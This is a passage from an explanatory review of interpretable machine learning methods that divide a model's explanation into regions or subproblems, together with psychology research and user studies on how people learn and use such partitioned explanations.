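A disagreement is a case where a rule and the complex model give different predictions. A shared feature is one that appears both in an outer condition and in the rules inside it. Penalising shared features makes it clearer which facts define the region and which lead to the prediction. The designer also limits the number of rules, the length of the longest condition and the number of regions.

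A doctor who wants to know how the model treats smokers can tell MUSE to use smoking in the outer conditions. This makes the explanation more relevant to the doctor's question, but it may lower fidelity, since the algorithm has fewer boundaries to choose from.

*Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju and Caruana, 2017) tested an earlier version on a neural network that diagnosed depression from the records of about 33,000 people. With five regions, the explanation matched about 85% of the network's predictions. LIME, a popular method that fits a linear formula around a single case, needed about 20 local explanations to do as well. This comparison somewhat overstates how compact the five-region explanation is, because each region can contain several rules.

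Anchors, the local rules proposed by Ribeiro and colleagues, also have conditions that define where they apply. The algorithm starts from one prediction and adds conditions to a rule one at a time. For each candidate rule, it generates altered versions of the case that still meet the conditions, and checks how often the complex model's prediction stays the same. Among the rules that reach the required precision, it selects the one with the greatest coverage. But it builds each anchor around a different case, so a collection of anchors is not a partition, as the anchors may overlap or leave some cases unexplained.

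### A formula for each region

Rules suit predictions with a few possible answers, such as "depressed" or "healthy". For a quantity such as a house price, a linear model tree divides the cases into groups and gives each group its own formula. An ordinary decision tree would predict the same price for every house in a group.

Bo and colleagues build the tree as follows:

1. Choose a feature and a threshold, such as a living area of 2,500 square feet.
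2. Fit one linear formula to the cases below the threshold and another to the rest.
3. Add up the errors of both formulas.
4. Repeat this for every feature and possible threshold, and keep the split with the lowest total error.

The algorithm could then split each region again, but Bo and colleagues stopped at two. Because they were building a surrogate, the errors are the differences between its predictions and the complex model's.

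To reduce the number of weights a reader has to remember, Incremental XAI gives base weights for the larger, "typical" region and describes the other region by how it differs. If *x*ᵣ is the value of feature *r*, *w*ᵣ its base weight and Δ*w*ᵣ the addition, the estimate is

- Σᵣ *w*ᵣ*x*ᵣ for a typical case
- Σᵣ (*w*ᵣ + Δ*w*ᵣ)*x*ᵣ for any other case

In the house-price example, the base weight for a bathroom is $17,000. For houses of at least 2,500 square feet, the model adds $51,000, giving a total of $68,000 per bathroom.

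The algorithm chooses all the weights together by minimising

Σₖ (*ỹ*ₖ − *ŷ*ₖ)² + λ Σᵣ |Δ*w*ᵣ|

Here *ŷ*ₖ is the complex model's prediction for house *k* and *ỹ*ₖ is the explanation's estimate. The second sum penalises the size of the additions. If an addition improves fidelity too little to offset its penalty, the algorithm sets it to zero and the reader can use the base weight in every region. With four features and two regions, separate formulas need eight weights. If two of the additions are zero, the incremental version needs only six.

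Bo and colleagues measured fidelity on 21,613 house sales in King County, USA. The complex model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The explanations used living area, number of bathrooms, grade and age. The table shows the average difference between each explanation's estimate and the forest's prediction.

| Explanation | All houses | Under 2,500 sq ft | 2,500 sq ft or more |
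|---|---|---|---|
| One global formula | $68,400 | $54,300 | $107,000 |
| Two separate formulas | $48,500 | $35,100 | $85,100 |
| Base weights plus additions | $53,800 | $41,300 | $87,700 |
| A local formula for each house | $32,400 | $26,900 | $47,000 |

A single split reduced the average error by 29%. The penalty on additions undid about a quarter of that improvement, mostly by making predictions for smaller houses less accurate, even though the additions don't apply to them. This is probably because the algorithm can shrink an addition by moving the base weight towards the value that suits larger houses, and the new base weight then suits smaller houses less well.

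Local formulas were the most faithful, but a reader would need a new one for almost every house. Even with two separate formulas, the estimates for larger houses were still far from the forest's predictions, and further than the global formula's estimates were for smaller houses.

The benefit of splitting varied between datasets. For the fuel efficiency of cars, splitting at 92 horsepower reduced the average error from 1.91 to 1.08 miles per gallon. For the risk of heart disease, splitting at age 58 reduced it only from 18.2 to 15.5 percentage points. In both cases the incremental version was almost as faithful as two separate formulas. However, Bo and colleagues didn't test a single formula of the same length, so the extra weights may explain some of the improvement.

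They also tested the divided formulas as replacements for the random forest. For house prices, two formulas closed just over half the accuracy gap between one formula and the forest. For heart disease, the forest made correct predictions for 85.4% of patients, compared with 69.9% for one formula and 71.5% for two. Dividing a simple model can make it a better explanation without making it accurate enough to replace the complex one.

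### Splitting where features interact

A linear formula gives each feature a constant weight within its region. Regional effect methods allow a feature's effect to follow a curve, and they use interactions between features to choose the regions.

These methods start with a what-if curve for each past case, like the curves for Alex's credit score. In a model that predicts hourly bike rentals, each curve shows how the prediction changes with the hour, and the average of the curves is the usual global explanation of the hour's effect. If the hour interacts with another feature, the individual curves have different shapes, and the average may resemble none of them. For example, rentals peak during the morning and evening commutes on working days, but have one broad peak around midday on days off.

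Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, introduced a method called GADGET that looks for regions where the curves are similar. It first centres each curve, so that a day with more rentals at every hour doesn't count as different. If *h*ᵢ(*x*) is the centred curve for case *i*, and *h̄*(*x*) is the average curve in region *A*, the variation in that region is

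Σₓ Σᵢ (*h*ᵢ(*x*) − *h̄*(*x*))²

where the sums cover the feature's values and the cases in *A*. GADGET tries every allowed split, adds up the variation on both sides for all the features of interest, and keeps the split with the lowest total. It then repeats the process inside each new region.

A simplified example shows why this finds interactions. Suppose that moving from 3 am to 8 am raises the predicted rentals by 400 and 420 on two working days, and by 40 and 60 on two days off. The average increase is 230, and the squared differences from it add up to 130,000. Splitting by working day gives averages of 410 and 50, and the squared differences from each group's own average add up to 400. If a split by temperature instead grouped the increase of 400 with 40, and 420 with 60, the total would be 129,600, so GADGET would not choose that split.

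Herbinger and colleagues prove that enough splits will remove all of this variation if the algorithm can split on every feature involved in the interactions. People usually stop much earlier to keep the number of regions manageable. *Effector* (2024), a software package for these methods, scores how much each average curve hides and uses the scores to select the features worth splitting.

GADGET uses one set of regions for several features, which can divide some of them needlessly. In the bike model, humidity doesn't interact with anything, but it would still get separate curves for working days and days off because the hour needs them. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) avoids this by giving each feature its own regions. The resulting model, called CALM, has the form

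prediction = *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ,ᵣ₍ᵢ₎(*x*ᵢ)

where *r*(*i*) is the region that determines which curve to use for feature *i*. For the hour, the region depends on whether it is a working day. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

CALM makes the predictions itself, but it uses a more complex model to learn where to split. It proposes regions for the features whose effects vary most in that model, then keeps only the regions that noticeably improve a simple imitation of the model. This second step removes duplicates. For example, splitting either feature's curves could capture an interaction between the hour and working days, so one split is enough. Finally, CALM fits a curve for each region to the original data.

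CALM was more accurate than a model with one curve per feature on 11 of 24 datasets and about equally accurate on the other 13. It closed about a third of the accuracy gap between that model and XGBoost, a widely used complex model, and added an average of only eight curves. Some other models represent each interacting pair of features as a surface. One of these was more accurate than CALM on 11 datasets and less accurate on one, but its predictions don't split into one contribution per feature.

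Separate regions for each feature can also make a curve misleading. In the bike model, temperature matters during the day but barely at night, so the model switches to a different temperature curve between 6 am and 7 am. Someone who used only the hour's curve to work out how the prediction changes between 5 am and 8 am would get too low a number, because crossing this boundary also switches the curves for temperature and year, which adds between 36 and 334 rentals. CALM marks such hidden jumps with a dotted line and an arrow, but a reader has to know what they mean.

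### Dividing the task into subproblems

Lenders have long divided credit scores by subject. In the FICO score, the best known in America, payment history counts for 35% and the amount owed for 30%. The length of a person's credit history, new credit and the mix of credit types make up the rest. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a more flexible model on the same principle, using about 10,000 applications for loans secured on homes.

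They sorted 23 features into ten groups, called subscales, according to what each feature describes. One group, for example, contains three measures of how long a person has had credit. Each group has a small model that uses only its own features to predict the risk of default:

*r*ₖ = σ(*b*ₖ + points for the features in group *k*)

The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any total into a probability between 0 and 1. A second formula combines the ten risks:

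*r* = σ(*b* + α₁*r*₁ + α₂*r*₂ + … + α₁₀*r*₁₀)

None of the α weights can be negative, so a higher risk in one group can never lower the final risk.

A reader can start with the ten groups and open only those that matter. For one applicant with a final risk of 95.2%, the largest contributions came from late payments (1.973 points) and the length of the credit history (1.947 points). One of the main reasons in the first group was that no more than 95% of the applicant's accounts had always been paid on time. In the second group, one of the main reasons was that the average age of the accounts was no more than 48 months.

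The model correctly predicted 73.8% of outcomes, compared with 73.6% for a similar model without groups and 73.2% for the best version of XGBoost. These results are too close to rank the models, so the groups made the model easier to divide into parts without clearly reducing accuracy. This may not hold for other kinds of data. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), which describes an earlier version of the model, notes that most algorithms perform about equally well when each feature is meaningful by itself, as the features in this data were.

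Each group's risk is based only on the information in that group, while the final risk combines all ten groups. If the group based on an external credit rating gives a risk of 81.9%, that is the estimated chance of default for someone about whom the lender knows only the rating. A reader could easily mistake it for the applicant's actual risk, or expect the ten risks to add up to the final one. The model also adds up the groups' contributions before converting the total to a probability, so it can't make a short credit history add points only when the applicant has also paid late.

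Chen and colleagues relied on knowledge of lending to form the groups. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) instead groups features by how a model uses them. It studies models that add up the outputs of small neural networks, each of which uses a few features. The method links any two features that the same network uses, then puts all features connected by a chain of links into one group. With *m* groups, the model becomes

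*F*(*x*) = *b* + *G*₁(*x*₁) + *G*₂(*x*₂) + … + *G*ₘ(*x*ₘ)

where *x*₁ now stands for all the features in the first group, and so on. This equals the original model exactly, because no interaction crosses from one group to another. But the groups can become large. If loan size interacts with savings, and savings interact with age, all three end up together even if age and loan size don't interact directly. In a model with many interactions, a single group might contain almost every feature, and the division would be little help to a reader.

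Groups that follow the model's interactions may also make little sense to people, and finding meaningful groups automatically is still difficult. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, argue for explanations based on small groups of related features with values typical of a class. Image recognition already uses parts like these, but they write that nobody has successfully extracted them from tabular data.

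### Choices that every method has to make

More parts usually mean higher fidelity or accuracy, but with diminishing returns. In the tests of CALM on predicting quantities such as prices, one level of splits closed 17% of the gap between a model with one curve per feature and XGBoost, two levels closed 37%, and three closed 49%. The typical number of interactions a reader had to track rose from about two to five and then ten. Smaller regions also contain fewer past cases, which makes the formula or curve for each one less reliable.

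The boundaries that give the highest fidelity may be hard to read. Bo and colleagues allowed only thresholds on a single feature, because other methods can produce conditions such as "16 × bathrooms + 120 × grade is less than 697", and few people could tell at a glance whether a house meets that condition.

Another approach is to group cases with similar explanations first and look for boundaries afterwards. *Regional Explanations* (2026) groups cases in which the same features are important, then turns the groups into regions, but notes that the cases in a group may not otherwise be similar. Two applicants could be in the same group because income was decisive for both, although one is rich and the other poor. Chan, Yuan and colleagues (2018) also group local explanations in *SUBPLEX*. They point out that the same data can be grouped in many ways and consider the choice partly a matter of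 human judgement, so their software lets people explore the groups. Herbinger and colleagues warn that grouping cases first can produce misleading interpretations, so they search for readable splits directly.

Trees avoid overlaps and gaps because each case follows one path to one leaf, but independent rules don't guarantee this. In Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec's experiments, between 14% and 22% of cases matched no rule or more than one, so the prediction depended on a default answer or a tie-breaker. The two-level surrogate for the depression network did better, with an overlap of 1% to 2% and coverage of 95% to 98%.

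Finally, the regions should stay much the same if someone refits the model to slightly different data. Otherwise a reader may learn a boundary that reflects chance. CALM's developers fitted it to five overlapping samples from each of the 24 datasets. For 71% of the features, the regions depended on exactly the same features in all five versions. But that figure includes features that every version left undivided, and CALM proposes regions for only about half of the features. Agreement on the features it did divide could therefore be considerably lower. The thresholds were steadier. Among the rules that appeared in at least three of the five versions, 73% had thresholds that varied by no more than a fifth of the feature's standard deviation.

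## How people learn a problem in parts

Even a faithful, readable and stable partition can fail if people can't learn its parts or don't know when to switch between them. Psychologists have studied both problems in experiments unrelated to explaining predictive models.

### Knowledge in separate pieces

In 2000 the psychologists Lewandowsky and Kirsner asked expert firefighters to predict how simulated wildfires would spread. Fires tend to spread uphill and with the wind. When the wind blows downhill, a fire may climb against a light wind but follow a strong one down. The experimenters labelled some fires "to be controlled" and others as back-burns, which firefighters light in the path of a wildfire to starve it of fuel. Although the label makes no physical difference, the firefighters expected an identical fire to climb the slope when it was labelled a back-burn and to go downhill with the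 wind when it was labelled "to be controlled".

Their experience probably explains the contradiction. Crews light back-burns only in light winds, when the slope matters most, while most of the fires they have to control occur in strong winds. The firefighters seem to have learned a simple rule for each kind of fire and then applied whichever rule matched the fire's label. Psychologists call this knowledge partitioning.

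Lewandowsky, Kalish and Ngang tested the idea on non-experts in 2002. Participants learned a U-shaped relationship based on the same physics. As a downhill wind gets stronger, a fire climbing the slope slows until wind and slope balance. Beyond that point, the fire spreads downhill faster and faster. Most examples from the falling half of the curve had the label "back-burn", and most from the rising half had the label "to be controlled". Control groups learned only one half.

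Participants then made predictions for new combinations of wind and label. When they saw a strong wind labelled "back-burn", they answered much like people who had only learned about light winds. They didn't apply what they had learned about strong winds under the other label.

Not everyone learns this way. In *Knowledge partitioning in categorization*, Yang and Lewandowsky (2004) had people sort rectangles that each contained a vertical bar. A rectangle belonged to category A if the difference between its height and the bar's position fell between a lower and an upper limit. In training, rectangles near the lower limit were one colour and rectangles near the upper limit were another. Half the rectangles of each colour belonged to each category, so colour alone didn't help people sort them, but people could use it to tell which limit mattered.

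About a third of the participants learned one limit for each colour and ignored the other. They put a rectangle far above the upper limit in category B if it had the colour that went with that limit, but put the same shape in category A if it had the other colour. A slightly larger group used both limits, whatever the colour.

In later experiments with the same two limits and several kinds of shape, 14 people out of 100 relied completely on colour, 17 relied on it partly and 58 used both limits. The reliance on colour disappeared when the shapes were easy to learn and returned when the experimenters made the same kind of shape harder to sort. People seem to split a task into parts when it is too difficult to learn all at once.

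*Population of Linear Experts* (2004) proposes a theory of how people learn relationships between quantities. It assumes that people always divide a complex task into parts. In this theory, they approximate a curve with several straight lines and learn when to use each, much as a linear model tree gives each region its own formula. If the theory is right, a partitioned explanation divides the problem for readers, who would otherwise attempt to do so themselves.

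### A rule first, then its exceptions

People can also divide a problem unequally, into a rule that covers most cases and a few exceptions. Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley (1994), in *Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning*, proposed a model of this called RULEX. Navarro (2005), in *Analyzing the RULEX model of category learning*, sets out its steps:

1. The learner tries a rule based on one feature and drops it after a single mistake.
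2. If every such rule fails, the learner looks for one that is right often enough, using either one feature or a combination of two.
3. Once the learner has settled on a rule, they start to memorise the cases it gets wrong.

If no rule is good enough, the learner memorises individual cases without one.

*A rule-plus-exception model for classifying objects in continuous-dimension spaces* (Nosofsky and Palmeri, 1998) illustrates the model with nine objects from a well-known experiment, each with four features that take the value 1 or 2.

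| Category | Objects |
|---|---|
| A | 1112, 1212, 1211, 1121, 2111 |
| B | 1122, 2112, 2221, 2222 |

No single feature sorts all nine objects correctly. The rule "if the first feature is 1, the object is an A" works for seven of them, and a learner who also memorises the two exceptions, 2111 and 1122, will get everything right. A rule about the third feature works equally well, with 1121 and 2112 as its exceptions.

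These two learners would give the same answers for the original nine objects but could disagree about new ones. For 1221, the rule about the first feature gives A and the rule about the third gives B. The learner using the third feature might still answer A, because 1221 resembles the exception 1121. People can therefore generalise from exceptions as well as from rules.

Memorising gets harder as exceptions accumulate. In Navarro's version, a learner who has already stored *m* exceptions remembers the next one they meet with probability

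σ × γᵐ

where σ is the chance of storing the first exception and γ measures how much room is left in memory after each. If σ is 0.8 and γ is 0.5, the chance is 80% for the first exception, 40% for the second and 20% for the third. A learner gets further chances whenever the rule fails again, so even a poor rule can eventually lead to perfect answers.

RULEX matched people's average answers about as well as a leading exemplar model, which assumes that people store the cases they have seen and classify new ones by how similar they are to those. RULEX was much better at predicting how many people would give each pattern of answers to the experiment's seven new objects. The exemplar model failed badly at this, probably because the averages combined answers from people using different rules.

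Exemplar models are still a serious alternative because, as Nosofsky and Johansen point out, they can account for many results that look like evidence of rules. Nosofsky and Palmeri don't consider RULEX sufficient by itself and want a model that combines rules with memory for cases. In the rectangle experiment, the answers of people who relied on colour support this combination, since Yang and Lewandowsky could reproduce them with a mixed model but not with a pure exemplar model.

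If people learn a rule and then its exceptions, teaching the rule first should help. In *Learning exceptions to the rule in human and model via hippocampal encoding*, Heffernan, Schlichting and Mack (2021) had people learn which flowers preferred sun and which preferred shade. Each category had an exception that looked more like a typical flower from the other category. One group saw the exceptions from the start, and the other first saw them in the second of three rounds of training.

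In the final test, the group that saw the exceptions later did better on them than the group that saw them from the start. Their accuracy, estimated from the researchers' statistical model, was about 68%, compared with 53% for the other group and 50% for guessing. Nearly all of the benefit came from one exception. People who saw it from the start got it wrong more often than chance, as they would if they were applying the general rule to it. The delay made no reliable difference to accuracy on the other exception, which had more in common with its own category.

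These learners had feedback and saw the same exceptions many times. Without such help, a rule may keep people from learning its exceptions, as it did for those who were asked to explain while they learned.

### Teaching the parts before the whole

Material is hard to learn when its elements make sense only in relation to each other. Someone can learn the words of a foreign language one at a time, but has to consider several words together to understand its grammar. *Cognitive Load Theory and Complex Learning* attributes the difficulty to working memory, which can hold only a little new information and loses almost all of it within about 20 seconds unless the person rehearses it. These limits don't apply to knowledge already in long-term memory.

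Pollock, Chandler and Sweller (2002), in *Assimilating complex information*, used this idea to design a two-phase teaching method. Learners first studied the elements of complex material in isolation, so that they could deal with them one at a time, and then learned how the elements interacted. Across four experiments, this helped people who knew little about the subject but not people who knew more. The more knowledgeable learners could presumably already treat several elements as one, so they needed a simplified version less. The first phase also leaves out the relationships that make the material understandable, so a learner who stopped there would know the elements but not how they interact.

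People can sometimes combine what they have learned about the parts of a problem without help. In a computer task from *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization* (Dekker, Otto and Summerfield, 2022), participants moved a pirate to a place on the screen that depended on a coloured shape. In one version, colour determined the horizontal position and shape the vertical position, or the reverse. Participants trained on only nine of the 25 coloured shapes. These nine covered every colour in one shape and every shape in one colour. Participants then had to find the right place for the other 16.

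Some people saw all the training examples for one feature before those for the other, while the rest saw the same examples in random order. Among those who learned the training examples well enough to be included, 47 of the 58 who saw one feature at a time could combine the features correctly, compared with 36 of the 60 who saw the examples in random order. But the features were easy to combine, because a colour indicated the same position whatever the shape.

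Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023), in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, used a problem whose parts depend on each other. Participants watched "magic eggs" change the length of a stick. Each egg multiplied the stick's number of segments by its number of stripes, then subtracted its number of spots. An egg with two stripes and one spot would turn a stick of three segments into one of five (2 × 3 − 1).

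Everyone in the main comparison saw the same six examples in two sets of three. When the set that showed only the effect of stripes came first, 37.8% of participants worked out the full rule, compared with 6% when the more complicated set came first. Most people in the second group invented elaborate rules to explain the complicated examples, and half of those people kept or extended their rules after seeing the simple examples.

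Learning a part first also affected how people joined the parts. In another version, the examples fitted two rules equally well:

- (stripes × segments) − spots
- stripes × (segments − spots)

For the egg above, the first rule gives five segments and the second gives four. When participants learned about stripes first, about a quarter stated the first rule and almost nobody stated the second. When they learned about spots first, only 8.7% stated the first rule. Participants had seen the same evidence by the end in either order, so knowing both parts didn't determine how they would combine them.

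An early lesson can also get in the way if it competes with the full account instead of forming part of it. Lewandowsky, Kalish and Griffiths (2000), in *Competing Strategies in Categorization*, taught people to rely on a predictor that was usually right, then showed them a diagram of a more complicated relationship that would have given perfect answers. The effect of stripes remained true after people learned about spots, but to use this diagram people had to abandon a predictor that had worked fairly well. People often resist such a change. Kalish, Lewandowsky and Davies, in *Error-driven knowledge restructuring in categorization*, argue that people switch only if they are dissatisfied with what they know and have a usable alternative.

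### Dividing the possibilities changes the odds

Dividing a problem can also distort people's judgement of how likely each part is. A person who knows nothing about *K* possible events, exactly one of which will happen, might reasonably give each a probability of 1/*K*. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) suggests that people start from these equal shares even when they know more, and then adjust too little. Their answers therefore depend on how someone else has divided the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence.

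Fox and Rottenstreich illustrated this in 2003 with two questions about the weather. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes or no, so splitting the probability equally gives Sunday 1/2. "Which day will be the hottest?" suggests seven, so an equal split gives Sunday 1/7. In four studies, the wording of a question pulled people's answers towards the corresponding equal split.

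*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such judgements as a weighted combination of the evidence for an event and the equal shares. If an event includes *j* of the *K* possibilities on the list, this can be written as

judged probability = (1 − *w*) × probability based on the evidence + *w* × *j*/*K*

Suppose the evidence implies a 10% chance that a flat will sell for more than $1 million, and a person gives the equal shares a weight of 0.3. The table shows how the person's answer depends on the price ranges on the form.

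| Price ranges on the form | Equal-share probability of more than $1 million | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|
| One below $1 million, one above | 50% | 22% |
| Three below, one above | 25% | 14.5% |
| One below, three above | 75% | 29.5% |

The judged probability doubles between the last two rows although the evidence is the same. Splitting a branch of a fault tree made the branch seem more important, perhaps for the same reason.

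A later replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supported partition dependence but found it more nuanced and dependent on context than expected. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports the same bias even when people could express uncertainty by giving a lower and an upper probability instead of a single figure.

### Predictions for partitioned explanations

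None of these experiments gave people a partitioned explanation of a model, so we can only predict from them how people would use one. Most participants also learned from examples and had to remember what they had learned. People who can look back at an explanation may benefit less from having it divided into parts, and may also make fewer of the mistakes described below.

Within a single region, readers should do better with a partition than with one formula for everything, because they have fewer relationships to consider at once. The gain should be largest for people new to the subject and for models that are hard to understand as a whole. There may be no gain for experts or for models that are easy to understand.

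Readers should make more errors when a question crosses a boundary. Unlike the label on a fire, the condition that defines a region determines which formula applies, so readers are right to use a different formula on each side. But they may fail to change formulas when a case moves from one side to the other. Suppose the owner of a house with three bathrooms extends it from 2,400 to 2,600 square feet. In Bo and colleagues' example, this crosses the boundary, and the contribution of the bathrooms rises from $51,000 (3 × $17,000) to $204,000 (3 × $68,000). A reader who keeps using the formula for smaller houses would miss that $153,000 increase. If readers did as well on such questions as on questions within a region, the comparison with knowledge partitioning would be wrong.

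Readers will probably have trouble with explanations divided by subproblem when they have to combine the parts. The pirate task suggests that people can combine parts whose effects add up. If the effect of one part depends on another, as with the stripes and spots, readers may understand each part and still reach the wrong total, and the order in which they read the parts may influence which wrong total that is.

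RULEX suggests that base weights plus additions should be easier to learn than two separate formulas, because this format gives a general pattern and then the exceptions to it. This advantage should shrink as the number of additions grows and readers start to forget some of them. Readers who have already used a single formula for all houses may also see no reason to learn the additions unless they first see that formula fail.

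Finally, readers may misjudge how many cases each region contains. Judging from the average errors in the King County data, only about a quarter of the houses had 2,500 square feet or more. Readers who see two regions without this information are likely to start by assuming an even split, so they would probably overestimate the number of large houses. Their estimate should rise further if a designer split the large houses into three regions. Printing the share of cases beside each region would be an obvious remedy, though people don't always make full use of frequencies.

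## Whether divided explanations improve understanding

If people learn a difficult problem more easily in parts, they should understand a model better when each region has its own explanation. Bo and colleagues gave this last premise of the argument about short models its most direct test, using the explanations they had built for house prices in King County.

### One formula or two

Participants had to predict what the random forest, the complex model behind the explanations, would estimate for each house. The researchers recruited people online and turned away 336 who failed questions about how to read an explanation, which left 160. Each person learned from one of four types of explanation:

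- one global formula for every house
- two separate formulas, with a boundary at 2,500 square feet
- base weights for smaller houses, with additions for larger ones
- a local formula for each house, fitted to similar houses

Each of the 30 trials had three pages. On the first page, people saw a house's features but not the weights, and estimated both the forest's prediction and the figure the explanation would give. On the second, they saw the explanation and estimated the forest's prediction again. The third showed them the forest's actual prediction, so they could learn from their mistakes. The average house price was $589,800.

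| Measure | Better groups | Worse groups |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the forest, explanation hidden | Two formulas, base plus additions, local: $172,600 | Global: $270,100 |
| Error in predicting the forest, explanation in view | Two formulas, base plus additions, local: $66,000 | Global: $145,100 |
| Error in estimating the explanation's figure | Two formulas, base plus additions: $134,200 | Global, local: $231,600 |
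| Time per house, explanation hidden | Global, base plus additions: 46.8 seconds | Two formulas, local: 55.7 seconds |

People who learned the global formula were the worst at predicting the forest's output, whether or not they could see the explanation. Bo and colleagues had expected people with local formulas to do worst once the explanation was hidden. Those people did have trouble with large houses, where both groups with divided explanations did better. The size of that advantage is unclear because the paper gives $104,600 both as those two groups' average error and as the amount by which they beat the others, whose average error it gives as $292,800. These figures can't all be right, but the paper consistently reports smaller errors for the groups with divided explanations.

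The base weights with additions were as quick to use as the global formula. People who learned them predicted the forest about as well as people who learned two separate formulas. They didn't remember most of the weights reliably better than anyone else, but they recalled the fixed amount in each formula more accurately than people with global or local formulas.

Participants didn't notice these differences. They rated all four types of explanation as somewhat helpful, with an average of 0.84 on a scale from −3 to 3 and no reliable difference between groups. People given the global formula made errors more than twice as large as everyone else's while the explanation was in view, but they found it about as helpful as the other groups found theirs.

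In earlier interviews with 14 students, most preferred explanations whose weights varied between houses, but their reasons weren't always sound. One student thought extra floor space should add less to the price of a large house, but in the explanation with additions it adds $215,000 per thousand square feet for large houses and only $95,000 for smaller ones. Another believed that the base weights with additions were more accurate, although they match the forest slightly less well than two separate formulas do.

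The experiment has several weaknesses as a test of the premise. People took a tutorial on their own type of explanation before the screening questions, so a harder type may have excluded more people and left a more able group. Half of the test houses were large, compared with about a quarter in the data, which gave more weight to the cases that the global formula explains worst. Bo and colleagues also chose King County partly because a single formula was already very accurate for the New York flats used in earlier experiments, so the results apply to a problem where dividing the explanation had room to improve on a single formula.

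The experiment also had no group without an explanation. People given the global formula may have applied it too widely, or they may just have learned less from it. The average errors don't show whether their estimates were biased towards what the formula implied, which would indicate overgeneralisation.

### Rules that state where they apply

Earlier studies tested explanations made of rules. The paper that proposed decision sets, whose rules each apply on their own, compared one with a rule list fitted to the same medical data. Forty-seven students on a data-mining course saw either the decision set, which had 12 rules, or the list, which had 11.

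The students answered ten true-or-false questions about whether certain facts were enough to be sure of a diagnosis, such as whether a smoker with a respiratory illness must have lung cancer. They also described, in their own words, the patients who would receive each of two diagnoses.

| Result | Decision set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
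| Average time for a correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |

The true-or-false questions test scope well because students had to recognise when the facts didn't settle the diagnosis. However, a rule list also divides patients into groups, so the study shows the benefit of stating each group's condition in full, not of having groups at all. Length may also have contributed, since the list averaged 8.5 conditions per rule, counting the earlier lines a reader has to rule out, compared with 3.2 for the decision set.

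Even when students had all the rules of the decision set in front of them, a common mistake was to describe a disease using only one of the rules that led to it, as if that rule were the full account.

MUSE puts rules inside larger regions. Its developers ran a similar test with 33 people. Each participant saw one of three explanations of a neural network that diagnosed depression, then answered five questions, such as whether they could be sure that a 65-year-old woman was healthy. Accuracy was 94.5% with MUSE, and participants took 160 seconds on average. The figures were 89.2% and 231 seconds with a decision set, and 83.7% and 369 seconds with a rule list.

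The difference in accuracy between MUSE and the decision set is too small to mean much, amounting to about three answers out of 55 if the groups were equal in size. The difference in time is larger. Another 11 people saw versions of MUSE whose regions matched the question, such as regions for smokers when the question was about a smoker. They answered 98.3% correctly, in 78 seconds on average. The researchers marked answers against the explanation, not the neural network, so someone could get full marks and still be wrong about the network wherever the two disagreed.

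Anchors, which are local rules, also specify the cases they cover. Their developers tested whether people respect that limit by asking 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict a model's output for new cases, first with no explanation, then after one explanation and then after two. The explanations were either anchors or local linear formulas. Students could answer "I don't know", and the researchers told them to predict only when very confident.

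The table covers models that predicted income and reoffending. The percentage of all cases that students got wrong can be estimated from how often they answered and how often those answers were right.

| Explanations seen | Income: answered | Income: wrong | Reoffending: answered | Reoffending: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 36% | 64% | 11% |
| One linear formula | 89% | 28% | 55% | 1% |
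| One anchor | 43% | 0% | 25% | 1% |
| Two linear formulas | 79% | 8% | 63% | 17% |
| Two anchors | 62% | 8% | 45% | 2% |

After seeing one anchor for the income model, students declined to answer most questions and were right every time they did answer. Students who had seen one linear formula answered twice as often and got more than a quarter of all cases wrong. This is some of the clearest evidence that stating a condition can prevent overgeneralisation, but the effect isn't consistent. After two explanations of the income model, both groups gave wrong answers equally often. For the reoffending model, wrong answers became much more common after a second linear formula.

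Caution also led to fewer correct answers overall. After one explanation of the income model, students with a linear formula correctly answered about 61% of all cases, compared with 43% for students with an anchor.

That cost may explain why another experiment found no clear benefit from anchors. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), 32 students had to predict a model's output for every case, before and after seeing explanations. Accuracy rose with anchors by 5.0 percentage points for income and 1.7 points for film reviews, but either change could have been due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for income ranged from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 14. Local linear formulas raised accuracy for income by 11.3 points.

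In one example, the anchor for a positive film review was the word "bittersweet", and students had to predict the model's output for a version with "teary" in its place. The anchor didn't apply to the new version, so it didn't help them, and only 7 of the 13 answers from students given various explanations were correct. A careful reader would have said that the explanation left the question open, but the test didn't reward that answer. A full partition would avoid this problem, because a case outside one region always falls inside another.

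### Ranges, related tasks and groups

More recent experiments have tested explanations that resemble partitions in some ways. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, studied counterfactual explanations that give ranges. For example, such an explanation might state that a house would pass a certain price if it had between 130 and 160 square metres, rather than giving the single value of 140. The range shows where the conclusion applies, much as the condition for a region does.

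The 236 participants each saw either ranges, single-point counterfactuals, feature-importance scores or no explanation. They first estimated the true prices of houses while looking at an AI's predictions and any explanations. People who saw ranges came closer to the true prices than people who saw no explanation. The other two types of explanation didn't reliably improve on the estimates people made without one, but the three types didn't differ reliably from one another.

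The researchers then removed the predictions and explanations and asked people what the AI would predict for new houses. No group did reliably better than any other. The ranges had helped people use the predictions they were shown, but had not taught them to work out the AI's predictions on their own.

This result seems to conflict with the King County experiment, where people who had learned from divided explanations did better even when the explanations were hidden. Practice may account for the difference. Bo and colleagues' participants tried to predict the forest's output in every trial, saw the right answer each time and spent a median of 96 minutes on the study. Röber and colleagues' participants finished in 16 to 30 minutes. The type of explanation may also matter, because a range describes what would change one prediction, whereas a region's formula applies to every case in the region.

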